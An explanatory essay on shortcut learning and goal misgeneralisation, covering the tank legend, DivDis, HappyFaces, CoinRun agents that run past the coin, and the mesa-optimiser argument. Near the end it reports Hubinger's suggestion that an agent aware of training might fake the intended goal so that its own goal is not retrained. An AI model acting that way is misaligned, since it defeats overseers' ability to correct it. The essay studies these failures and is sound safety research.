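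A single strength score for each feature can't fully predict which one a model will learn. A model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hesitant, sad ones learned to recognise mood, but when the confident passages were sad and the hesitant ones happy, it learned to recognise confidence. The researchers couldn't explain why. When they added one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, the model classified the last combination correctly in 69% of cases, but it usually failed when one feature was much stronger than the other. If the same is true of images, adding photographs of untraced dogs to the training data might not stop a classifier from labelling a traced kitchen as a dog.

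An AI system carried out most of this work under human direction. The researchers are fairly confident in the overall pattern, but they think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong. All the features were from text, so we can't tell from the ratings how a compression trace in an image would rank against a dog.

### Which parts of the setup matter

Neither the labels nor the loss determines the dog classifier's answer for an untraced dog, so some other part of the training setup does. The table lists candidates from these studies and the evidence that each can move the boundary.

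| Part of the setup | Can it change the boundary? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Yes, but sometimes hardly at all | Networks responded differently to pixelated pictures and an unfamiliar camera, but nearly all followed colour over shape |
| Architecture | Yes, often modestly | Three designs preferred colour, but Scimeca and colleagues found the ResNet20 less extreme |
| Augmentation | Yes | Cropping, colour changes, blur and noise all changed shape bias |
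| Resolution | Probably, but these studies didn't vary it separately | Filtering out fine detail weakened the class-blur shortcut in the experiments by Kim and Sandoval-Segura |
| Length of training | Yes | Three times as much training raised shape bias from 55.2% to 62.2% |
| Learning rate | Yes | Higher rates increased shape bias |

The clearest effect of architecture appears in a network whose design rules out one of the features. BagNet-17 classifies an image from patches 17 pixels wide without using their arrangement, and Hermann and colleagues found that it learned texture more easily than shape. Differences among ordinary architectures were smaller than those from augmentation.

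The effect of training length can also reverse during a run. In an Inception-ResNet v2, the share of texture answers peaked very early and then declined. But in the linear dog example, more training turned a correct answer for the untraced dog into a wrong one.

A larger input size would preserve more of a photograph's JPEG grid, so resolution is worth testing directly. An engineer could train the same network on the same files at two input sizes and compare the results on conflict images, using several seeds per size to check that any difference isn't just variation between runs.

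## The tank detector and labels that fit two concepts

Changing the crops or the learning rate can move a decision boundary, but to do this deliberately, an engineer has to know which rules are competing. Alternatively, the training procedure can find a second rule that fits the labels, and a person can then choose the one they meant. Researchers often introduce the problem with a story about tanks.

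### A story with no known source

In a common version of the tank story, the US Army wanted a neural network that could spot camouflaged tanks among trees. Researchers took 100 photographs with tanks and 100 without, and trained the network on half of them. It labelled the other half perfectly, but when the Pentagon tried new photographs, it did no better than chance. All the photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and all those without came from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

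The story has the same structure as the dog dataset, with two full cells, two empty ones, and held-out pictures that share the flaw. It is also probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects retellings from several decades and finds no primary source. The citations tend to lead back to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called the story a legend. The versions disagree about the decade, the army, the number of photographs and whether the tanks were photographed in sun or under clouds. In the version that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told in 2011, someone had developed two rolls of film differently, which would make the cue a processing artifact rather than the weather.

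The legend may have grown out of a question from Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist. In 2013 he recalled attending a talk about tank detection some fifty years earlier and suggesting that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. He didn't claim that anyone had confirmed this. The talk may have been about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a paper in 1964 on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. If so, Fredkin was probably wrong about their final system, because they reduced the photographs to black-and-white outlines with a filter that removes overall brightness. The Army then classified their later reports, so they couldn't publish results that might have corrected the story.

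*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that people should stop telling the tank story, partly because a legend doesn't show how common the problem is, and offers real cases instead. In one, the machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one box at a time and so one class at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, and a heatmap showed that the classifier was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich advises randomising even when you don't know what you are controlling for. If the dog team had mixed all its pictures together before anyone processed them, the resizing program would have marked both classes alike.

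### Tanks in sunshine, forests in shade

According to the same essay, a modern network trained in the normal way is highly unlikely to fail exactly as in the story. Engineers usually standardise brightness, vary it at random during training, and start from a network that has already learned about edges and shapes from other pictures. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, of the start-up Aligned AI, still produced the failure by collecting pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days and fine-tuning a CLIP model on them.

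The model separated the training pictures perfectly. The researchers then gave it unlabelled pictures with a weaker link between tanks and light, and sorted a random 30 by how confidently it answered "tank". Tanks and forests were mixed together, with many empty forests at the tank end. The researchers concluded that the model was using brightness, but a sunny day also changes shadows and the colour of the sky. Darkening a single tank photograph step by step would have been a more direct test. Pretraining had not prevented the shortcut, but the researchers had made the correlation perfect on purpose and don't mention random brightness changes in training, so the remake is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

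Their algorithm then used the unlabelled pictures to find a second hypothesis about what the labels meant and a classifier that followed it. The researchers looked at the pictures on which the two classifiers disagreed most strongly to see how the hypotheses differed, and two pictures were enough to show the difference. The original classifier called one a tank and the other a forest, while the new classifier gave the opposite answers, which were correct. According to Leask and colleagues, the new classifier also labelled the rest of the unlabelled pictures correctly.

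They didn't explain how the algorithm found the second hypothesis. When a reader asked, they replied that it implemented their ideas about "concept extrapolation" and that a forthcoming paper would give the details. Without a description of the method or any failed attempts, a reader can't tell whether brightness and tanks were easy to separate. The story also changed again in Armstrong (2026), *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, which describes what seems to be the same remake, but with the tanks photographed on a cloudy day.

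### Noticing the ambiguity, then asking

In 2016, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, listed the problem among eight research topics under the name "inductive ambiguity identification". Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, ask how to train a system that detects when the training data leave the right answer highly underdetermined, and that consults a person only then. In their version of the story, the Soviet tanks are in sunshine and the American ones under clouds. They want a classifier that would recognise that it had no examples of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask about them. (They also pass on Dietterich's insect story, with microscope slides in place of the vials he describes himself.)

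A classifier's confidence doesn't reveal this kind of ambiguity. In the linear dog example with c = 1 and a = 2, the dog rule gives an untraced dog a score of 1 and the trace rule gives it −1. Every training picture also scores 1 or −1 under both rules. The untraced dog is therefore as far from each rule's boundary as the training pictures are, so each rule classifies it just as confidently.

Taylor and colleagues discuss several existing techniques that might help. One is a Bayesian classifier, which keeps a range of possible values for each parameter. If one parameter represents how much the light level matters, its prediction for a Soviet tank under clouds becomes uncertain. This only works if someone includes the right parameter, and nobody on the dog team would think to include one for pixel alternation.

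Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one, and guarantees that the set contains the correct label in, say, 95% of cases. The guarantee requires new cases to be statistically like those used to calibrate the method. If the dog team calibrated it on held-out pictures, where the trace always matches the label, the set for a picture of a dog without the trace could easily contain only "not a dog".

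Active learning comes closer to resolving this ambiguity. The system keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far and requests labels that would rule some of them out. For example, a picture of a tank in sunshine, labelled "American", rules out the hypothesis that the label refers to dark pictures. But Taylor and colleagues note that this work usually assumes either very simple hypotheses or test data from a distribution the system could sample during training.

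Yudkowsky has described how the questions can go wrong. Brightness is a simple concept, so a system would probably learn it first. Suppose it then asks about cases near its current boundary by showing the user random pixel patterns of medium brightness. The user doesn't know the purpose of the questions and answers each time that the pattern is not a tank. These answers raise the threshold until only very bright pictures count as tanks. The system has located its boundary more precisely, but it is still sorting pictures by brightness, which has nothing to do with tanks. To ask a better question, it would need a second hypothesis about what the user meant.

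*Ambiguity Detection* proposes a classifier that outputs "I don't know" for images far from its training data. The training loss would include a penalty based on the share of all possible images that the classifier assigns to any known class. For the dog dataset, this would favour labelling a picture "dog" only if it has both a dog and the trace. An untraced dog might then get "I don't know" instead of a wrong answer, but so might nearly every picture that users send from their phones. *Ambiguity Detection* does not test the proposal with experiments, and it acknowledges that the space of images is too large to measure by ordinary sampling.

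### One network with two answers

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, published a complete algorithm, DivDis, for finding a second rule and choosing between the two. It needs a labelled training set and a collection of unlabelled pictures from the setting where people will use the classifier. The network has one shared body and two or more output layers, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. Training minimises

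Σ label loss of head i + λ₁ · Σ I(i, j) + λ₂ · Σ KL(i)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the second and third terms. The first term makes every head fit the training labels. The second is the mutual information between the answers of each pair of heads on the unlabelled pictures:

I(i, j) = Σ p(a, b) · ln [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled pictures that get answer a from head i and answer b from head j, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each head separately. The result is zero when one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. The third term compares each head's mix of answers with the mix the engineers expect, so a head can't satisfy the second term by labelling every unlabelled picture a dog.

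Rewarding disagreement might seem simpler, but it doesn't ensure that two heads use different features, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another uses exactly the same ones. Suppose a quarter of the unlabelled pictures in the dog dataset fall in each of the four cells. One of the earlier rules labels a picture "dog" only when it has both the dog and the trace, and the other does so when it has either.

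| Rules followed by the two heads | Pictures with the same answer | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, trace | 100% | 0.69 |
| Trace, opposite of trace | 0% | 0.69 |
| Dog, both | 75% | 0.22 |
| Both, either | 50% | 0.08 |
| Dog, trace | 50% | 0 |

In the last two pairs, the rules disagree with each other equally often, but only the dog and trace rules are independent. The third term of the loss also penalizes the "both" and "either" rules, because they label 25% and 75% of these pictures as dogs when the correct share is 50%.

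Once the heads make different predictions, a person has to choose one. The most efficient way is to label the pictures on which the heads differ most and keep the head that gets most of them right. Labelling random pictures also works but takes more labels. Heatmaps can make new labels unnecessary if they show that one head responds to the wrong thing.

### How well the heads separate

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds after removing every training picture of a bird against a mismatched background. The unlabelled pictures still included such birds. The table gives accuracy with two heads or two networks in the worst of the four cells.

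| Method | Worst-cell accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two networks trained separately | 34.8% |
| The same, keeping the better one after new labels | 36.0% |
| An earlier method by Teney and others that keeps gradients at right angles | 33.4% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The second row shows that new labels help little if both networks have learned the background. The figure for the earlier method comes from Lee and colleagues' own implementation. On the same task, DivDis with four new labels beat two methods that used 128. One added the labelled pictures to the training set, and the other retrained only the last layer.

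Another test joined a handwritten digit and a photograph into one picture. In training, a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, and the vehicle was the intended concept. Ordinary training did no better than guessing on the unlabelled mixture, while DivDis reached over 75%. A single label was enough to pick the better head. Heatmaps could also distinguish the heads here, because one used the digit half of the picture and the other used the vehicle half.

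The experiment closest to testing a processing trace used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting tumours. The hospitals that supplied the images prepare and scan their slides differently. The training data were about 456,000 labelled images from some hospitals and 600,000 unlabelled images from another. DivDis correctly classified 90.4% of test images from an unfamiliar hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best other method tested. The experiment didn't identify which features the heads used, so the improvement could have come from something other than separating tumours from traces of the scanner.

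DivDis did less well on the original versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, where training includes some conflict images. Each method's result depends on how engineers tune its settings. If somebody has recorded the shortcut for each tuning picture, engineers can tune for the highest accuracy in the worst cell. Otherwise they have to use average accuracy. The table gives worst-cell accuracy in both situations, with figures for the other methods from an earlier paper.

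| Method | Waterbirds, shortcut recorded | CelebA, shortcut recorded | Waterbirds, not recorded | CelebA, not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 85.6% | 55.0% | 81.0% | 55.0% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 77.2% | 44.1% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 62.0% | 36.1% |

DivDis hardly depends on the extra records, which matters when nobody has noticed the trace. But 55% is close to chance when there are two possible answers, and Puli and colleagues got 57.5% on CelebA with ordinary training and no records of the shortcut, although the two setups differ. Faces vary in many ways besides hair colour and gender, so with only two heads, the second may have learned something else.

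### Which features come apart

Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the tank remake, uses "concept extrapolation" for the task of extending a concept to situations where the features that used to define it no longer occur together. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes pictures of one handwritten zero above another, labelled "zero", and pictures of a handwritten one above another one, labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But any piece of either digit, such as the upper left curve of a zero, is also enough to predict the label, so the labels fit hundreds of rules.

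Unlabelled pictures help narrow down which features are worth treating as separate hypotheses. If they include a zero above a one, the top and bottom digits can differ, so each is worth treating as its own hypothesis. If they instead include digits whose left half comes from a zero and right half from a one, the useful division is between the left and right halves. Two features that always occur together in the unlabelled pictures remain one hypothesis, however different they seem to a person.

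Aligned AI turned the task into a public benchmark, HappyFaces. The labelled pictures are smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" written on them and unsmiling faces with the word "SAD". The expression and the word always match, so the labels fit both recognising expressions and reading words. The unlabelled pictures include some where the two conflict, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". An algorithm has to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word. If both classifiers read the word, they would score 100% on the word and 50% on the expression, for an average of 75%, so only a higher average is good evidence that the algorithm has separated the two features.

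The difficulty depends on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled pictures that are conflict images. Aligned AI found that DivDis tended to work best at a mix rate of around 50%, because its loss penalizes mutual information between the heads. With equal numbers of each kind of conflict image, the two correct classifiers have a mutual information of zero at a mix rate of 50%, 0.37 at 10%, and 0.64 at 1%. At low mix rates, the loss therefore rewards the heads for disagreeing about more pictures, including ordinary ones that both should get right. The company's own method, which it had not published, reportedly scored about 92% at a mix rate of 10%.

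A program could also do well on HappyFaces by sorting the unlabelled pictures into four clusters, using the labelled ones to identify two of them, and trying both ways of assigning the other two. Cropping off the words would work too, but an entrant would need to know already what the two features are and where to find them, and nobody on the dog team knows this about the trace.

### Armstrong's value generalisation programme

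In August 2026, Armstrong proposed a larger programme called "value generalisation", which aims at AI systems that extend human values correctly to new situations. He divides it into three parts. The system must first recognise that its situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters for its values. It must then work out which features should guide its decision, and finally make the decision and criticise it. The second part resembles the search for another hypothesis about tanks.

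Armstrong accepts that a well-trained image model could probably pass his tank benchmark if it had seen enough tanks and forests. He doesn't count this as a solution, because it adds the unfamiliar cases to the training data instead of teaching the system to handle them. The distinction matters for a system that will meet situations nobody has thought of. A team that only wants to recognise dogs could settle for extra data, provided it came from sources that process pictures differently.

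Armstrong also claims that current language models lack the human ability to generalise, though he says his plan doesn't depend on this claim. To illustrate it, he described a plucked chicken to a Claude model as a small, pale, stupid fellow, and the model took this to mean a human. One reader objected that a short phrase gives a model far less information than a person gets from seeing the bird. Another argued that people overestimate how much worse these models generalise than humans do.

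Other readers asked what the research would involve in practice, and Armstrong declined to give all the details because he expects the work to make AI systems more capable as well as safer. He favours a company over an academic project partly because a company can keep its methods private. He says early results are promising, but outside researchers can't check the method against the published code for DivDis.

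### Applying DivDis to the dog pictures

The dog team would first need unlabelled pictures from outside its original two sources, including some dogs without the trace and some other subjects with it. It might find these by downloading pictures from many websites, provided that some of those sites use the same resizing program.

Photographs straight from users' phones would fill only one of the empty cells, since none has the trace. The trace rule would label all of them "not a dog". A head that always gives the same answer has zero mutual information with any other head, so the second term of the loss would not penalize it. If the team expects half the phone pictures to show dogs, the third term would add a penalty of 0.69 times λ₂. If λ₂ is large enough, training would push the heads away from the trace rule without any labelled phone pictures. This relies on a rough estimate of how often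 users photograph dogs.

The person who chooses between the heads doesn't need to see the trace or know that it exists. The program might show a photograph that one head classifies as a dog and the other does not. The person can plainly see a dog and labels it as one, which counts against the trace rule. Finding out what the rejected head was using would be harder. In the tank remake, the two most disputed pictures made the difference obvious, but the dog team would see ordinary dogs and kitchens, and a heatmap might not help with a trace that covers the whole picture.

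One label may not be enough to single out a head. Suppose four heads follow the four rules that fit the dog labels. An untraced dog labelled "dog" eliminates the trace rule and the rule that requires both features. The dog rule and the rule that accepts either feature remain, and separating them requires a label for a kitchen image with the trace. In general, each correct yes-or-no label can at best halve the number of remaining heads, so 20 heads could need five or more labels.

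DivDis also uses the new label to choose between rules the heads have already learned, so the label doesn't have to overcome the network's bias toward the stronger feature. In ordinary training it does, and adding labels may not be enough. In the experiments that ranked text features, adding one of the two missing combinations to the training data left the model wrong on the other in about a third of cases.

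The person can choose only among the rules the heads have learned. Many of the dog pictures may show grass, collars or fur, and each could support another rule that fits most or all of the labels. With two heads, one might learn the trace and the other the grass. If the grass head did better on the disputed pictures, the person's answers would select it, and the team would have a grass detector with some evidence in its favour. Adding heads makes it more likely that one of them recognises dogs, but the loss doesn't require it. Lee and colleagues trained 20 heads on points in a plane and found that together they covered the possible straight boundaries, though photographs allow far more rules than that.

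### Giving conflict images more weight

Most earlier remedies train a single rule and change how much each picture counts. Group DRO concentrates on whichever cell of the table currently has the highest loss. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first network, gives extra weight to the pictures it got wrong, and trains again. Deep Feature Reweighting trains a network normally, then retrains its last layer on a small set with equal numbers of pictures from every cell.

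Reweighting could work with 100 conflict images among 10,000. Giving each conflict image a weight of 99 makes the four cells equally important. A rule that uses only the trace is then right on half the weighted data, while a dog rule that makes mistakes on 4% of pictures is still right on 96%. A first network that relied on the trace would get the 100 conflict images wrong, so JTT could find them without anyone knowing what the trace was. That first network's training would have to stop before it memorised them. Puli and colleagues' warning about reweighting still applies if training continues long after the network fits every picture.

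The original dog dataset has no conflict images to weight. A first network that had learned the trace would make no errors, so JTT would have no images to emphasise, and Group DRO would balance two cells in which both rules already classify every image correctly. In Lee and colleagues' test with digits and vehicles, both methods did no better than guessing when the correlation was complete. The gap between these methods and DivDis closed as the researchers added conflict images.

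Labelling a few new photographs would supply the missing cells, but using Group DRO or Deep Feature Reweighting also requires knowing which cell each picture belongs to. For Waterbirds, anyone can sort the pictures by looking at the background. To sort the dog pictures, the team would need a program that detects the trace. If they knew enough to write one, they could instead run every photograph through the same resizing step.

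## CoinRun and the step from labels to goals

A program that takes actions can learn the wrong rule for the same reason a classifier can. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in a game or another environment, and training adjusts its weights so that actions that led to a reward become more likely. The reward takes the place of a classifier's labels. If two goals earn the same reward in every training situation, the reward can't be used to tell which one the engineers meant. The best-known demonstration uses a video game called CoinRun.

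### A coin that was always on the right

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents play levels they haven't trained on. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can test an agent on new ones. But the new levels also have the coin at the far right, just as held-out pictures in the dog dataset carry the same trace as the training pictures. An agent that avoided the dangers and ran right would score as well as one that headed for the coin.

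*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin beside the wall at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place the player could reach. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The result was consistent across random seeds.

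Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. If the agents had run into the enemies, that would have been a failure of capability.

An agent that runs right will touch some coins by accident, so the number of coins it collects doesn't show what it was heading for. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how often a player would touch an invisible coin. Their agents reached the end without touching the coin less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

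### Which wrong goal?

The agents might have learned to go to the wall where the coin used to be, which would fit this behaviour as well as "move right" does. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. An agent that had learned to reach the wall should have stopped there, but in all 114 cases where the agent got to the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right.

The agent's network has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The two learn together, and training uses the critic's estimates to judge the actor's choices. The researchers compared these estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no clear difference. When the player could pass through the wall, the estimate was highest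 just before the wall and fell once the player had gone through. The actor's choices therefore fit "move right" and the critic's estimates fit "get to the wall", although the agent was rewarded for neither.

Two other games gave similar results. In a maze where the reward was always a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, the agent kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. In another version of the maze, it followed colour over shape in 89% of 102 tests, as the image classifiers had. In the second game, the agent was rewarded for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures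 of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

### Moving the coin in a few levels

When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and a larger share helped more. These levels correspond to conflict images, which a classifier can memorise while keeping the shortcut. Memorising 2,000 game levels is probably harder, which may be why the small share worked here, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

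*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a later paper with a similar title, repeated the experiment and found another remedy. Agents trained with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect it anywhere in the level. The coin never appeared in the other 80% during training, but its position varied enough that running to the end was an unreliable way to collect it.

The maze agent needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent did better as the region grew, but it still relied on location until the region was quite large. The number of exceptions an agent needs therefore depends on the task, and nobody could have worked out the 2% figure from the rules of CoinRun.

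### Asking a person which goal was meant

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to solve the problem in *CoinRun* without putting any exceptions in the original training set. The team found two hypotheses and let a person choose between them, the same general approach as in the tank remake, which Armstrong, Leask and Gorman had also made.

The agent first trained on ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by going right, and recorded its first 50 steps in each without receiving any reward. An algorithm compared these recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two guesses about what the reward was for. One guess gave a high score to reaching the right-hand end, and the other to getting the coin. A person looked at one typical image for each guess and picked the coin. The agent then practised for 100,000 steps in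 the new levels, using the chosen guess in place of a real reward.

The researchers also tested a "prudent" agent that didn't need a human to choose between the two guesses, because it pursued their average. The table gives results for 50,000 new levels with moved coins.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of both guesses | 65.42% |
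| Pursues the guess that a person picked | 71.70% |

The standard agent beat a policy of always moving right by only 3.63 points. With so many levels, the difference can't be due to chance, but the standard agent was also better at avoiding enemies and not getting stuck, which could explain it. Armstrong and colleagues scored their agents differently from Langosco and colleagues, so their results aren't directly comparable.

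The agent that used the human choice still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how an agent trained on the real reward in the same levels would do, so it's hard to say how many of those misses were due to difficult levels. Extra practice may also explain part of the agent's advantage over the standard agent. Its behaviour is better evidence than these results that it had learned the intended goal. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it, while the agent that used the human choice went back for the coin. But the algorithm is proprietary, so outside researchers can't check how it arrived at two such useful guesses.

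### Why a reward may not pin down a goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) made the general argument before these experiments and called the problem unidentifiability. It describes an agent rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" lead to the same moves in all these mazes, and the reward depends on the moves, so it can't favour either goal. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the two goals lead to different places.

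Hubinger and colleagues are mainly concerned with a network that searches through possible plans and selects those that score highest on some internal objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser. If it always finds the best plan, training solves

θ* = argmax over θ of E[ O_base(π_θ) ], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, and π_θ is its policy, the rule by which it acts. O_base is the objective the engineers train for, O_mesa is the network's internal objective, and E is an average over training situations. The first formula selects weights only by how well the resulting policy scores on O_base, so it can select a network whose O_mesa differs from O_base if the policy scores equally well.

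This can happen even when the training data contain enough information to tell two goals apart. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward is for the light. An observer could tell from the delay that the button press itself earns nothing. But an agent that pursues button presses and one that pursues light will both press the button as often as they can, so both get the same total reward.

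CoinRun confirms the argument so far, that a reward can fit more than one goal. Hubinger and colleagues go further and conclude that most mesa-optimisers that do well in training will have the wrong objective, because many objectives can fit the training data and few of them are the intended one. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't show whether the agents contained a mesa-optimiser.

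### Does counting the wrong goals help?

That last step drew a strong objection in 2025, during online arguments about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the danger of superhuman AI. Defenders of its position argued that many possible AI systems would behave properly in training, and that most of them would not be what the programmers intended. A critic replied that the number of possible systems doesn't determine which one training will produce, because the rule a network learns isn't a random draw from all the rules that fit the training data.

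For example, suppose that one simple rule and a million complicated ones fit the same data, and that training is a billion times more likely to produce the simple rule than any particular complicated one. The chance that training produces one of the complicated rules is then only about one in a thousand. If the simple rule is the intended one, the number of complicated rules is no reason to worry.

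There is evidence that networks prefer simple rules. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with their complexity, so the preference has to be very strong to outweigh the greater number of complex rules. Researchers found that it was strong enough in networks that compute yes-or-no functions. However, *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that networks have no inherent bias towards simplicity. In its experiments with randomly drawn weights, some functions came up far more often than others, but whether these were simple depended on components such as ReLUs (units that replace negative numbers with zero).

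Engineers may therefore be able to change the preference. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues trained replacements for ReLUs that favour more complex functions. These worked better than ReLUs on several kinds of task, including some where a network would otherwise learn a shortcut.

The critic also disputed the book's suggestion that training the same AI twice might produce different preferences. Other researchers had found that networks from separate training runs are often linked by a path of small weight changes along which the loss stays low, and that different networks can learn closely matching internal representations. The first finding is weaker evidence against the book's suggestion than it looks, because the colour and orientation networks of Scimeca and colleagues were linked by such a path and still followed different rules.

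CoinRun supports part of each side's case. Agents trained with different seeds behaved alike, which suggests that training leads to a predictable goal instead of a random one, but that goal was not the intended one. "Move right" is simpler than "find the coin", at least for this network, so the preference for simple rules probably contributed to the failure.

Defenders of the book's position made a similar reply, that the simplest rule that fits the data may still be one the developers didn't want. The critic agreed that this is the right question and that nobody knows how to train an AI to have the full range of human values. The two sides still disagree about whether the rule that training prefers is harmful in a particular case. Counting the alternative rules can't settle that question, which the CoinRun researchers settled in their case by moving the coin.

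### Choosing the training data

The other main reply is that developers choose the data. If a network learns a simple rule that fits its data, people can predict much of what it will do from the data, and can add examples to correct it. Language models are the critic's main example. Developers first train them to continue text that people wrote, then reward answers that people or other models approve of. If the results of training were unpredictable, it would be hard to explain why this produces useful assistants.

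The usual reply is that developers don't know in advance which correlations to break. Moving the coin is an easy idea to have after reading about the experiment, but CoinRun was designed to study how agents generalise, and it still put every coin in the same place. A company could vary many features of its training tasks and miss the one that matters. An assistant's usefulness also shows only that training has worked in situations similar to those that people have rewarded.

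The critic accepted that looking at the data may stop working once AI systems train other systems on AI-generated data faster than people can read it. Developers may then reward the wrong things by accident. That would be a different failure from the one in CoinRun, where the reward was correct but the agent learned something else.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger considers a stronger version of the reply, in which training never stops and each new situation becomes part of the data. He argues that this only adds a way to correct mistakes. The agent still has to act in each new situation before training can use the result, so its first action depends on how it generalises. Correcting the agent afterwards is enough if the first mistake means missing a coin, but not if the mistake can't be undone.

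He adds that an agent might do well on the extra cases without having the intended goal. If it could tell that it was in training, it might temporarily pursue the engineers' goal so that training didn't change its own. No CoinRun result suggests that those agents could do this, so this part of the argument needs other evidence.

### When the simpler rule fits less well

Even data that rule out the wrong goal may not prevent a network from learning it. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make this case in *You Are What You Eat*, a position paper about how training data determine what goes on inside a network. They use a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many different weights can produce the same function. It gives the odds between a simple rule and a complicated one that fits slightly better:

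log-odds in favour of the simple rule ≈ c · ln n − d · n

where n is the number of training examples, c is how much less complex the simple rule is, and d is how much higher its average loss is. The first term grows slowly with n and the second grows steadily, so the simple rule can have the advantage at first but eventually loses it.

Suppose c is 100 and d is 0.01. With 10,000 examples, the log-odds are 921 − 100 = 821, which overwhelmingly favours the simple rule. With a million examples, they are 1,382 − 10,000 = −8,618, which favours the more accurate rule. The sign changes at about 117,000 examples. A developer with fewer than that could have correctly labelled conflict cases in the data and still get the simple rule.

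The formula is an approximation for large n, and it describes Bayesian inference, not gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments with small transformers in which training first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one that fitted better. This order matches the prediction, but it doesn't show that a large language model would learn a simple, harmful goal instead of a complicated, intended one.

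They conclude that testing a model's behaviour isn't enough and that developers need to understand how data produce a network's internal structure. They also answer two objections. The first is that machine learning has progressed this far with very little theory. They compare this to the early steam engine, which engineers also improved by trial and error until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and made a theory of heat necessary. The second is that networks may be too complicated to understand. They concede that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach, but point to recent success in finding recognisable concepts inside large language models.

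### How agents differ from classifiers

When the dog classifier is wrong, it mislabels a picture, and somebody may notice before anything else happens. An agent's mistake changes the situation it faces next. Langosco and colleagues argue that this makes a capable agent with the wrong goal more dangerous than an incompetent one, since it can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes, while an incompetent agent can only cause accidents. The worst outcome in CoinRun was a missed coin. The difference between classifiers and agents isn't absolute, because a hospital may act on a classifier's answer without checking it.

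Agents also get less information from each training example. A classifier can learn the right answer from the label "dog" whatever it guessed, but an agent learns from a reward only how well its own actions worked. An agent that always jumps over a coin never finds out what touching it would earn. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that an agent's behaviour helps determine its training data. Adding conflict cases may therefore do little if the agent never takes the action that would reveal the difference.

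A goal is also harder to observe than a label. An untraced dog picture is enough to show that a classifier doesn't follow the dog rule, because its answer is a single word. Researchers have to infer an agent's goal from a long series of actions. They first have to decide whether it has a goal at all, since, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, even a bottle cap behaves as if its goal were to act like a bottle cap.

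Langosco and colleagues propose a test for this. They calculate how probable a series of actions would be for an agent pursuing one of many possible goals, and how probable it would be for a "device", which just responds to its surroundings by fixed rules or at random. If the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, then

P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [ P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device) ]

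They tried this on paths across a grid. The calculated probability that an agent had produced the path was above 99.9% for one that led reliably to the target's old location, and about 7% for one that wandered at random after the starting point changed. The researchers had constructed the paths to represent each kind of failure, and they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The result also depends on which goals they include. A further difficulty is that different parts of one network may not fit the same goal, as the actor and critic in CoinRun show.

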